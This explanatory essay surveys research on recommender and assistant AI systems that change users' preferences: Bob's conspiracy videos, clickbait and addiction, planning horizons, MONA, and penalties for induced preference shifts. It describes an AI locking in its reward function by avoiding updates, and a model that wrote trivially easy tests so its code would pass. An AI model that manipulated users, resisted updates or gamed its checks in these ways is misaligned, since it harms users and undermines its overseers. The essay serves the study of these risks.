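Everitt and colleagues analyse such agents using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The AI can have an instrumental goal to change something only if a chain of arrows leads from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the reward, and even then it may not have one. Under current-reward-function optimisation, no such chain runs through the wireless update. Installing a generous reward function tomorrow doesn't help the AI, because it evaluates tomorrow by the function it has today.

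The AI's future decisions will depend on its future reward function. If it takes this into account, it has reason to protect its current function, and so lock it in, because a version of itself with different goals would do badly by the current ones. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the AI does this by avoiding the user. A variant of the design ignores the prospect of change and plans as if it will always pursue its current goals, so it has no reason to avoid an update. Carroll and colleagues regard this variant as essentially identical to initial reward with replanning.

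Replanning helps Bob in the version where he has a one-in-twenty chance of recovering at each step. An AI tied to his day-one preferences converts him again after every recovery. An AI that replans with his current preferences stops showing him conspiracy theories once he first recovers, because he then wants to be left alone, and he stays his natural self. But replanning does nothing to bring about that recovery, which takes 20 steps on average, and the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories until then. If he has no chance of recovering, he remains a believer for good.

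Derek does less well. When he is ambitious, he wants to be a poet, so the AI makes him one. Once he is an unhappy poet, he wants to give it up, so the AI stops. If his old ambition returns when he gives up poetry, the AI starts again. Each plan serves the preferences Derek has at the time, but the result is a cycle he would not choose in either state.

The kitchen robot's incentive also remains, even if the robot treats its own goals as fixed. The outcome still scores lower by the preferences of today's plates-lover if that person develops a taste for onions and wanders off, and the robot can predict this. Everitt and colleagues analyse reward functions that usually exist as computer programs, which don't act in the kitchen. When the reward function belongs to a person, the AI's action can change the person's preferences, which can change their behaviour and therefore the result that the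 AI is scoring.

### From one person to a society

Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the phrase "value lock-in" when discussing how advanced AI could fix the values of entire societies. Carroll and colleagues focus on the lock-in of one person at a time, but accept that the two kinds could overlap if the interaction is long and the system is used across society.

Scale matters because an individual can usually get help from outside. Bob's sister, who doesn't use the app, can tell him that he has changed. If everybody uses similar assistants, fewer people can do this.

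*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 paper by Nenad Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, models that situation. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, for 10,000 steps. Each person's values are a point $\mathbf{V}$ in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions for values relevant to the whole society and 20 for those of local communities. A second point, $\mathbf{M}$, is the assistant's model of those values. A third, $\mathbf{E}$, represents the values that would work best in current social conditions, and it drifts by 0.002 per step.

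At each step, people move a little towards $\mathbf{E}$ as they learn from experience, a little towards their neighbours in a social network, and a little at random. They also move towards $\mathbf{M}$, since the assistant reflects back the values it has learned. For one person without neighbours or random movement, the equations are

$$\dot{\mathbf{V}} = \alpha(\mathbf{M} - \mathbf{V}) + w(\mathbf{E} - \mathbf{V}), \qquad \dot{\mathbf{M}} = \lambda(\mathbf{V} - \mathbf{M})$$

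Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence (though the paper calls it "alignment strength"), $w$ is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its model.

If conditions drift steadily, the person ends up trailing behind them by a constant number of steps:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

The assistant trails the person by a further $1/\lambda$ steps. With the paper's default learning rate for people, $w = 0.05$, the formula gives these results:

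| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | Person's lag in steps | Assistant's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 42 |

At the default settings, the assistant doubles the person's lag. The paper proves that, for one pair of person and assistant under steady drift, a stronger pull always increases the total error, so any fixed pull above zero produces more error than none.

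People in the model don't notice, because they decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their own values, not how well it matches the world. The gap between person and assistant depends only on the drift and the assistant's updating speed. At the default speed, the gap is 0.02, which by the paper's formula makes the probability of use about 99.8%, whether the person trails by 40 steps or 120. The paper calls this a trust trap.

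The assistant's pull does modest harm while the world changes slowly. In the model, the fit between a person's values and current conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.997 under steady drift with no pull and 0.89 with a pull of 0.5. The pull does more harm after sudden shocks. When the social optimum moves by 0.8 units in the simulation, a stronger pull slows recovery, and recovery times rise sharply where $\alpha$ is above 0.25 and $\lambda$ is below 0.1.

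In a more extreme test, a shock of 1.5 units hits at step 30 of a 150-step run. People recover quickly if their assistants exert a pull of 0.1. If the pull is 0.5, they stay badly adapted and keep using their assistants, and the paper describes them as trapped.

"Trapped" seems too strong here. If we solve the equations for one person at the default learning rates, about 37% of the gap remains at the end of the run when the pull is 0.5, and about 6% when it is 0.1. The rest would also close if conditions then stayed the same, because the paper's analysis shows that in a static environment the assistant eventually catches up with the person and its pull disappears. So the model mostly shows AI slowing moral and social change, whereas Bob doesn't change at all, because a constant supply of videos keeps him a believer.

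The difference arises because people in this model never stop learning from the world. This is also why relearning cuts their lag from 120 steps to 40 in the table but does not help Bob. As $w$ approaches zero, the lag grows without limit. The severity of lock-in therefore depends heavily on how strongly things other than the AI keep influencing people.

An extension of the model weakens that outside pressure by letting the social environment follow people's values as well as shape them. Laws and institutions respond to public opinion at a rate $\kappa$, and the speed of social change settles at

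$$v = \frac{v_0}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

where $v_0$ is the speed that outside forces such as technology would produce alone. Suppose institutions respond as fast as people learn, so that $\kappa = w$, and the assistant updates at the default speed. With no pull from assistants, society changes at half of $v_0$. With a pull of 0.1 this falls to a third, and with 0.5 to a seventh. The paper calls this "double stagnation", since people and institutions hold each other back. Even so, the speed never reaches zero.

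The model can't show whether any of this slowing is bad, because it assumes that $\mathbf{E}$ is the right direction and so always treats lagging behind as a loss. The paper concedes that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to earlier values might protect people in such cases.

### When a society becomes more certain and less varied

A society can also get stuck on beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs through feedback between people and language models. In its Bayesian model, where people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, the two causes of lock-in are this feedback loop and people's excessive trust in what the AI tells them.

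An AI that learns from people could strengthen their false beliefs by repeating them. Suppose people start out undecided about a false claim, and one misleading observation makes it look twice as likely to be true as false. An AI learns the claim from them and repeats it, and they treat the repetition as new evidence. Once they have counted the same observation five times, they put the odds that the claim is true at 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If they had known that the AI got the claim from them, they would have stayed at 2 to 1.

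This differs from the lock-in of Bob's preferences because the population can be wrong about a fact, so later evidence could in principle correct them. But people who are 97% sure need much more evidence to change their minds than people who are unsure, and they may stop looking for it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also reports simulations in which the feedback loop reduces the diversity of people's knowledge and values. This loss appears before lock-in, so it is a possible early warning. The paper then looks for the same loss in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. It finds drops in concept diversity that coincide with the release of new model versions, and describes this as "partially supporting" the hypothesis.

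The hypothesis predicts a fall in diversity, but diversity may also fall because a new version attracts different users or leads the same users to bring different tasks. People who ask for more help with code will mention fewer concepts from religion, even if their religious views haven't changed. Even a real narrowing of what people believe would not show that they had become confident in anything false, or that they couldn't change course.

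Convergence doesn't require AI either. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, two groups whose best values lie at +1 and −1 both end up near 0 if social influence is strong enough compared with individual learning, whatever their assistants do. In the same paper, values that a developer writes into all assistants pull the groups together even when social influence is weak. Evidence that a population is becoming more alike therefore doesn't identify the cause.

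### When people ask to be held to their word

People sometimes want to be held to their earlier preferences, though so far this has looked like a failure. Alice, for example, asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. In a modern "Ulysses contract", someone with a recurring mental illness agrees while well that doctors may treat them during an episode, even if they refuse at the time. Advance directives set out what medical treatment people want if they later become unable to decide. These arrangements are valuable because they let a person's earlier preferences overrule their later ones.

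Ulysses differs from Bob in two ways. He foresaw the conflict and asked to be restrained, whereas Bob, who arrived as a believer, never asked anyone to stop him from recovering. Ulysses's objection to the restraint was also temporary. Once the ship has passed the Sirens, he agrees with his earlier self and is glad that his sailors ignored him.

A person bound by an advance directive may never regain the ability to agree with it. For example, a woman signs a refusal of life-saving treatment in case she develops severe dementia. Years later she has dementia, seems to enjoy her days, and catches pneumonia. Some people think doctors should follow the directive, because it expresses her considered view of her whole life. Others think they should treat her, because she seems content and no longer holds or remembers that view.

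An assistant that maximizes initial reward always follows the earlier self's preferences, so it would enforce the directive, tie Ulysses to the mast and keep Bob a believer. Alice also has no easy way to limit her request, because her initial reward function, $R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, can depend on the state of the world and the assistant's action but not on who she is at the time. She can't tell the assistant to refuse her when she is merely tempted and obey her when she has truly changed her mind.

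She can partly avoid locking herself in by tying her request to facts about the world. She might ask the assistant to refuse until her blood tests are normal, or to let her cancel the rule with a day's notice. Cravings usually pass within a day, unlike real changes of mind. This keeps the protection she asked for and lets her later selves end the rule, provided the assistant doesn't spend the day trying to change her mind.

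Societies bind themselves too, for instance with constitutions that make basic rights hard to repeal. But a constitution often remains in force after its writers have died, binding people who never agreed to it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* leaves this problem out, because no new generation ever replaces its 1,000 people. In a real society, assistants trained on the values of today's adults would also talk to children who had no part in choosing those values.

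## Would planning less far ahead, or further, solve it?

An AI that maximises real-time reward leaves Bob alone if it plans only one or two steps ahead, because influencing him increases its reward only over three or more. This suggests that keeping the planning horizon short could solve the problem without requiring a choice between his selves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that changing people can improve only a system's future performance, so a system that optimises only its present performance gains nothing by changing them.

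Engineers at YouTube instead explored longer horizons, partly to get rid of clickbait, which attracts the next click but does badly afterwards. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two recommendations by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes fifty conversations to wear down someone's loyalty to a political party, a system trained on episodes of ten conversations can't do this in training, so it can't learn that the tactic works. The same limit rules out equally slow but welcome influence, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

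A longer horizon also gives influence time to increase total reward. Changing someone usually lowers reward at first, as Bob's first conspiracy video does, and a system that stops counting too early leaves out the later gains that would outweigh this loss.

But a longer horizon also reveals harm that arrives late, provided that the harm eventually lowers the reward. A short horizon hides it.

### Clickbait and addiction

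Suppose a reader who trusts a news app scores an ordinary story at 5 and a clickbait story at 7. One clickbait story leaves the reader permanently disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader scores ordinary stories at 2 and clickbait at 0. An app that plans one step ahead shows the clickbait first, because it scores higher, and ordinary stories after that. Over ten steps its real-time reward is 25, whereas showing only ordinary stories would have earned 50.

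Planning two steps ahead is enough to prevent this. Clickbait followed by an ordinary story earns 9, while an ordinary story followed by clickbait earns 12, so the app starts with the ordinary story. If it replans after every story, the clickbait is always planned for the next step and never appears. If it plans the whole interaction once, it shows clickbait last, when there are no later scores to reduce. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the example, the best policy for real-time reward also shows clickbait only at the last step.

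The longer horizon helps here only because real-time reward includes the disillusioned reader's scores. Initial reward uses the trusting reader's scores for every story, so an app that maximises it shows clickbait at every step, however far ahead it plans.

Addiction may work the other way round. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to suppress clickbait, which allows the system to discover how to make users addicted. To add this to the example, suppose the app can hook a reader with four compulsive items in a row. The reader scores each of them at 3, and once hooked scores every further item at 9. (A reward function learned from clicks would record a compulsion as a strong preference.)

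Over six steps, hooking the reader earns 30, and five ordinary stories followed by clickbait earn 32. Over seven steps the totals are 39 and 37. If the app replans after every item, its behaviour therefore depends on its horizon as follows:

| Steps the app plans ahead | What it does to a trusting reader |
|---|---|
| 1 | shows clickbait |
| 2 to 6 | shows ordinary stories |
| 7 or more | hooks the reader |

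A designer who knew all these numbers could choose a horizon between two and six. But with other numbers there may be no safe range. If a single item, scored at 4, were enough to hook the reader, hooking would score 13 over two steps and the alternative would score 12, so every horizon would produce either clickbait or addiction. A real designer would also have to know what the system could lose and gain from every kind of influence available to it, including kinds nobody has thought of.

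### Influence that always pays in the end

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. The theorem covers models with finitely many states, no randomness and two selves. The person starts in state $s_0$ as the original self $\theta$. The AI can permanently turn them into the changed self $\theta'$ by taking a particular action in a state it can reach.

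The theorem compares long-run averages of real-time reward. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ with self $\theta$, the average is

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{U_{\text{RT}}(\text{first } n \text{ steps})}{n}.$$

Let $s'$ be the state just after the change, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never bring the change about. If there is some policy $\pi$ for which

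$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta') > \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta),$$

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if life after the change can earn a higher average reward than the best possible life without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

The proof compares the best policy that never changes the person with one that goes straight to the state where the change is possible, makes it, and then follows $\pi$. Call the difference between their long-run averages $g$. The influencing policy may fall behind at first, because it gives up reward on the way to the change. A finite system without randomness also ends up repeating a cycle, so either policy may be temporarily ahead or behind within its cycle. All of this together is worth at most some fixed amount $C$, which doesn't grow with the horizon.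 The advantage from influence does grow, by $g$ per step on average, so influence is ahead once

$$H > C/g.$$

A smaller $g$ postpones this point but can't prevent it. Making the change more expensive only postpones it too.

Bob doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he returns to his natural self after one step of inaction. If his conversion were permanent, he would fit it easily, because he would average 100 as a believer and 10 without the videos. The clickbait reader doesn't meet the condition, since a disillusioned reader averages at most 2 and a trusting reader who sees only ordinary stories averages 5.

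The influence may be welcome, as when a tutor puts someone through dull early lessons so that they learn to read. But a later self that merely reports higher numbers also meets the condition, and planning further ahead doesn't let the AI tell the two cases apart.

### Influence that pays only at middle horizons

Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which testing a few planning horizons to find a safe one could easily go wrong. The AI's first choice, between inaction and influence, commits it for the whole episode. Inaction earns a reward of 1 at every step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time, like a game that is tedious to learn, thrilling for a while and then increasingly dull.

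For two or more steps, the total for influence is

$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1} (11 - t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$$

and the total for inaction is $H$.

| Steps | Influence | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | −11 | 20 |

With a horizon of one step, the AI can't change the person, because the change takes two influencing actions. With two to five steps it can, but it gains nothing by it. With six to fifteen steps, influence is the better policy, and from sixteen onwards the dull period outweighs the thrill. A developer who tested the system at five steps and at twenty would see no influence either time, and might then deploy it at ten, where it would influence the person.

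In another example from Carroll and colleagues, influence earns 1 at every step, while inaction earns almost nothing at first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on forever. Influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. They consider this example contrived and expect that, in real cases, the best choice would switch only a few times, if at all, as the horizon grows.

### What a myopic AI still does

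The extreme case of a short horizon is myopic reward, under which the AI considers only the current self's score for the current step:

$$\max_{a_t} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

A myopic AI does nothing to natural Bob. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when he arrives, the AI shows them to him at every step, because each showing scores 100 at the time. This locks him in as firmly as optimizing initial reward does.

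Whether a system counts as myopic also depends on what we call a step. If each word or word fragment of a chatbot's response is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, since the rater judges the whole response at the end. If each response is one step, RLHF looks myopic, because it usually optimises only the next response. One response is long enough to flatter someone or hide inconvenient facts, so even a chatbot that is myopic in this sense can learn to tell people what they want to hear.

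Myopia also makes an AI less useful. A myopic tutor would never set an unpleasant exercise whose benefits come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this, in which the AI optimises one step at a time but an overseer does the looking ahead. The reward for an action is

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For example, Alice's assistant might suggest a boring cooking lesson and receive credit at once, because the overseer expects the lesson to help her. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

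Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the AI's incentive to control later states and rewards, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. A model trained with their method scored lower on the measured reward but much higher on a separate set of good tests. No one's preferences changed in this experiment, but it has the same structure as Bob's case because the ordinarily trained model used an early step to weaken the standard for a later one.

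The method leaves the AI with an incentive to win over the overseer now. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't fix sycophancy within a single response, and that it may reduce performance because the AI won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend it for today's systems. It also needs an overseer with some view of what a good future looks like. If the overseer is the believing Bob, he will approve of more conspiracy videos, so the designer still has to choose whose preferences count.

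### How myopic training can produce a far-sighted system

Many recommenders look myopic but may not be. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by the watch time it was likely to lead to over the whole session. A system like this predicts a score for each candidate and picks the highest, without searching through sequences of videos. But the company then retrains the predictor on what users did when given those recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this leads to the same policy as long-horizon planning if the predictions are accurate enough.

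For example, suppose a service predicts Bob's total score for the rest of a ten-step session and picks the action with the higher prediction. At first it shows him nothing except an occasional trial video to collect data.

In these data, a trial video at the start of a session gives a total of −120. Natural Bob scores the video at −100, influenced Bob scores the inaction that follows at −100, and the remaining eight steps earn 10 each. Doing nothing gives 100, so the retrained service still shows natural Bob no videos. But if Bob is already a believer and at least two steps remain, one more video raises the total by 90, so the service starts showing videos to believers.

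This changes the next batch of data. A trial video for natural Bob still scores −100, but the service now keeps showing videos to the person he becomes, and the other nine steps score 100 each. The total is 800, against 100 for doing nothing. After the second retraining, the service shows natural Bob conspiracy theories from the first step, as a ten-step planner would, although it has only ever picked the higher of two predictions.

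This happens because each retraining measures the long-run value of the current policy, and each greedy choice then improves on that policy. Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to solve long-horizon problems with the same two operations. Carroll and colleagues add that in real recommenders, long-term predictions are hard to get right, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder the results. Nobody had measured how much this weakens the effect. Even so, a safety case that relies on the system choosing one item at a time is weak if the system maximises a number that covers a month.

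The way developers select among systems can have a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a simple game in which a learner can defect or cooperate at each step. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. A myopic learner should always defect, so cooperation would show that something had made it far-sighted. Under ordinary training, myopic learners almost always defected.

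The researchers then trained many myopic learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but large populations often came to cooperate. One cause was that selection worked over a longer period than training, but it can't have been the only one, because cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is also receiving the extra point from last time, which makes cooperation look better than it is. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, made the same mistake without any selection in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

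Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. This mostly restored defection. Moving the learners failed in their simulation of a news recommender, where users became more interested in the topics of articles they saw, and satisfied users returned more often. There, selecting the most accurate recommenders made users' interests drift faster and further, whether or not the learners were moved.

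The simulation was crude, and the researchers had built the drift into it. They tested whether selection would increase the drift, and it did so only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. That is some reason to expect the problem to grow as systems improve. A company selects in much the same way when it tries several versions of a myopic recommender and keeps the one that retained the most users over three months.

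### Longer horizons for language models

RLHF typically rewards single responses and not whole conversations, as *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) notes, and this has accidentally protected language models, in part, from long-horizon incentives. Developers are now removing that protection because they want agents that can finish long tasks. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys methods that optimise entire conversations. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as a primary way to train agents for tasks that take dozens of calls to software tools.

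This training is still difficult because when the reward comes only at the end of a long task, it is hard to work out which actions earned it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still describes this problem as especially important. For now it probably limits influence on users too, since training that can't identify which of forty actions completed a task will also have difficulty identifying which remark changed a user's mind. But researchers are working on it. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, adds rewards for reaching milestones. These more frequent rewards don't shorten the agent's planning horizon if it still maximises their sum.

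Much of this work concerns websites and code, where the agent has little chance to change anyone's preferences. The three effects matter more when the task is a conversation with a person. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a way to train agents for whole conversations with customers using single-turn reinforcement learning. In these conversations, the agent may receive a reward only when the customer does something like make a purchase. It can earn that reward by finding what the customer came for, or by getting them to want something else over many turns.

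## Why does forbidding influence leave the AI with almost nothing to do?

Under each objective so far, the AI can sometimes gain by changing people, and adjusting the planning horizon only changes when it can. A designer could tackle influence directly by tying the AI to the person's natural course, which is how their preferences would develop if the AI did nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare three rules of this kind. Natural-shift reward scores the AI's behaviour by the preferences the person would have on their natural course. A stricter rule forbids the AI to change that course at all. Unanimous improvement allows a change only if every self the person could have rates the result at least as highly as inaction.

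### Scoring by the self who would have existed anyway

Natural-shift reward judges each moment by the self the person would have had at that moment without the AI:

$$U_{\text{NS}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. The probabilities matter when the natural course is uncertain. Suppose that, without her assistant, Alice would have a 70% chance of still avoiding fast food in June. Her stricter self's score for a June burger then gets a weight of 70%, and her more relaxed self's score gets 30%. The AI can't shift these weights, because they depend only on what would have happened without it.

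People outgrow some preferences on their own, and natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences they would have at that point if the AI did nothing. When Bob arrives as a believer, optimizing initial reward keeps him watching conspiracy videos permanently. Under inaction, he would be a believer for one step and his natural self from then on, so natural-shift reward uses the believer's scores for the first step and natural Bob's scores for the other nine. The best policy shows one video, which scores 100, and then stops, which scores 10 on each remaining step. Bob then returns to his natural self one step later than he would have under inaction.

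That protection lasts only if the AI works out the natural course once, at the start. If it recalculates at every step, Bob is still a believer each time, so the AI shows him one more video and keeps him a believer indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues get the same result for an AI that replans this way.

Natural-shift reward also permits harm that has nothing to do with replanning. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Without his assistant he would never become a poet, so he would keep his ambition. Natural-shift reward scores every step by that ambition, so the assistant talks him into poetry. A news reader who saw only ordinary stories would keep trusting the app, and a trusting reader scores clickbait at 7 and ordinary stories at 5. Showing only clickbait for ten steps therefore earns the app 70 points, although the actual reader, disillusioned after the first story, gives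 it 7 in total. In both cases, the reward keeps using the preferences the person had before the AI changed them.

Maximising natural-shift reward also stops an AI from helping people improve beyond their natural course. Suppose a pupil scores a maths lesson at −2 and a free afternoon at 1, and would never come to like maths by herself. After twenty lessons, she would score each further one at 8. Natural-shift reward still counts every lesson at −2, so a tutor that maximises it always gives her the free afternoon, however much she would have come to enjoy maths.

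### Forbidding any change

Since natural-shift reward leaves some influence in place, Carroll and colleagues also consider banning it. The AI maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the development of the person's selves exactly as it would have been:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

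Here $U_{\text{RT}}$ is the real-time total and $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of selves. The constraint stops the AI from steering people towards selves that give higher scores. The AI leaves natural Bob alone and doesn't push Derek into poetry. The news app keeps to ordinary stories, as long as the reader's state after the last story also counts.

The constraint rules out almost everything the assistant could do, because a self includes beliefs and moods as well as values. If the assistant tells Alice that her favourite salad bar has closed, she will score a trip there lower than before, so the assistant has changed her self. Cheering her up also changes it. The constraint is an exact equality, so even an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing her self violates it. The assistant can still do things that don't affect how she evaluates anything, such as backing up her files while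 she sleeps.

Carroll and colleagues tabulate the best policies for five small examples. Under the constraint, the AI does nothing in all five, if serving ordinary news counts as doing nothing.

The constraint also prevents the AI from intervening when a person is naturally changing for the worse. Suppose another website is slowly drawing Bob towards conspiracy theories, and his assistant knows a good rebuttal. The assistant isn't allowed to offer it, because that would alter how Bob's views would naturally develop.

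### Requiring every self to agree

A tutor or a therapy chatbot exists to influence people, so Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits influence when nobody could object to it. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total that self $\theta$ would give policy $\pi$. The AI may use a policy only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

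It picks an undominated policy from those that pass, meaning that no other permitted policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

The rule compares the total score a self gives a policy with the total the same self gives inaction, and never compares scores between selves. Adding 20 to all of a self's scores therefore makes no difference, so the AI can't raise its reward by turning someone into a more generous scorer, as it did in the ten-step example.

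For Bob, though, unanimous improvement permits only inaction. Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy theories in a share $p$ of the steps. Natural Bob's average score per step is

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

and inaction gives him 10. The policy passes his test only if $10 - 110p \ge 10$, which means $p = 0$. Influenced Bob's average is $200p - 100$, so he gains from every showing, but his gains can't make up for natural Bob's losses. If the AI tosses coins to decide when to show a video, $p$ becomes the expected share and nothing else changes.

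Neither the size of the objection nor the likelihood of the objecting self makes a difference. If natural Bob lost a hundredth of a point from each showing and influenced Bob gained a million, the only permitted share would still be zero. A self that the AI could produce with a probability of one in a million has the same veto as one that is certain to exist.

Bob has only two selves, and real people could have a great many. The set of permitted policies is the intersection of the sets that each self accepts:

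$$\Pi_{\text{permitted}}(\Theta) = \bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} \{\pi : EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\}$$

Each added self is another condition that a policy must meet, so adding selves can shrink the set of permitted policies but never enlarge it. Inaction always stays in the set, because a policy is ruled out only if some self rates it below inaction. Suppose each self has a 99% chance of accepting some helpful action, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 37% for a hundred selves and about 0.004% for a thousand. One person's real selves agree more than that, since they share a body and a history, but adding selves still can't enlarge the set.

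Adding selves leaves the AI with fewer permitted policies and makes the rule less useful for choosing among those that remain. One policy dominates another only if it is at least as good for every self, and each added self makes that harder.

### Where unanimity does permit action

Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. In this example from Carroll and colleagues, the AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Stuck Taylor likes both careers equally, the would-be cook prefers cooking and the would-be teacher prefers teaching, but all three rank staying stuck last. Any scores in that order will do, for instance these:

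| | Stay stuck | Cook | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor's score | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor the cook's score | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Taylor the teacher's score | 0 | 3 | 8 |

No policy is best for every self, so the case is normatively ambiguous, as Bob's is. But encouraging either career is better than inaction for all three selves, and neither career dominates the other. The AI must therefore encourage one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules from social choice theory might divide the gains fairly among the selves.

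The AI can help Taylor because Taylor's possible selves disagree only to a limited extent, but making the AI more persuasive can reduce the help it is allowed to give. Suppose it could also turn Taylor into a musician, who rates both jobs at −1 because they leave no time to practise. The musician is now a reachable self with a veto, so the AI may no longer encourage either job outright, even if it would never have mentioned music.

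Selves could also misreport their scores to secure their favourite career. If Taylor the cook claimed to rate teaching at −100, the AI could no longer recommend teaching outright. If Taylor the teacher said the same about cooking, no lottery between the two jobs would satisfy both selves. The AI could then only do nothing, which is the outcome each self likes least.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee that the influence is benign, either. Carroll and colleagues find that it permits frightening the man who drinks one unit of water but wants to drink two, an outcome they mark as hard to assess. Once frightened, he drinks two units but wants to drink three. His original self approves because he now drinks the amount he wanted. His frightened self scores the new situation at −5 but would score the old one even lower, because one unit is further from his new target. The anxiety lowers both of the frightened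 self's scores equally, so he can veto a policy for its effect on his water intake but not for making him anxious.

### Charging for influence instead of banning it

A designer who wants a useful system could let the AI influence people but penalise it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and two colleagues tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), before the dynamic-reward paper. They define two "safe shifts", which are preference changes they trust not to be particularly harmful, and penalise a recommender for moving people away from them. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen items, which stands in for having no recommender.

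The recommender then maximises

$$E_{\text{current}} + \nu_1 E_{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 E_{\text{natural}}$$

where each $E$ is an expected engagement score, summed over time. The first term scores the recommended items by the preferences the user has at that moment. The others score the same items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have had under random recommendations. In effect, the formula adds together real-time reward, initial reward and natural-shift reward, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ that the designer chooses. Recommending something that only a changed user would like earns points on the first term and loses them on the others.

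The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. They also tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see. With all three terms weighted equally, and with training on the true simulated users, the recommenders earned these totals:

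| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences into a single region. Users engaged with what it showed them, but their earlier selves would have found that content worthless. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to the safe shifts.

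The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised long-horizon system also got less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, and a company that cared only about engagement would plan ahead without the penalty. The improvement in the last column is less informative than it looks, because the penalised system was trained on the same sum that is used to evaluate it in the table. The difference in how users' preferences developed is fairer evidence.

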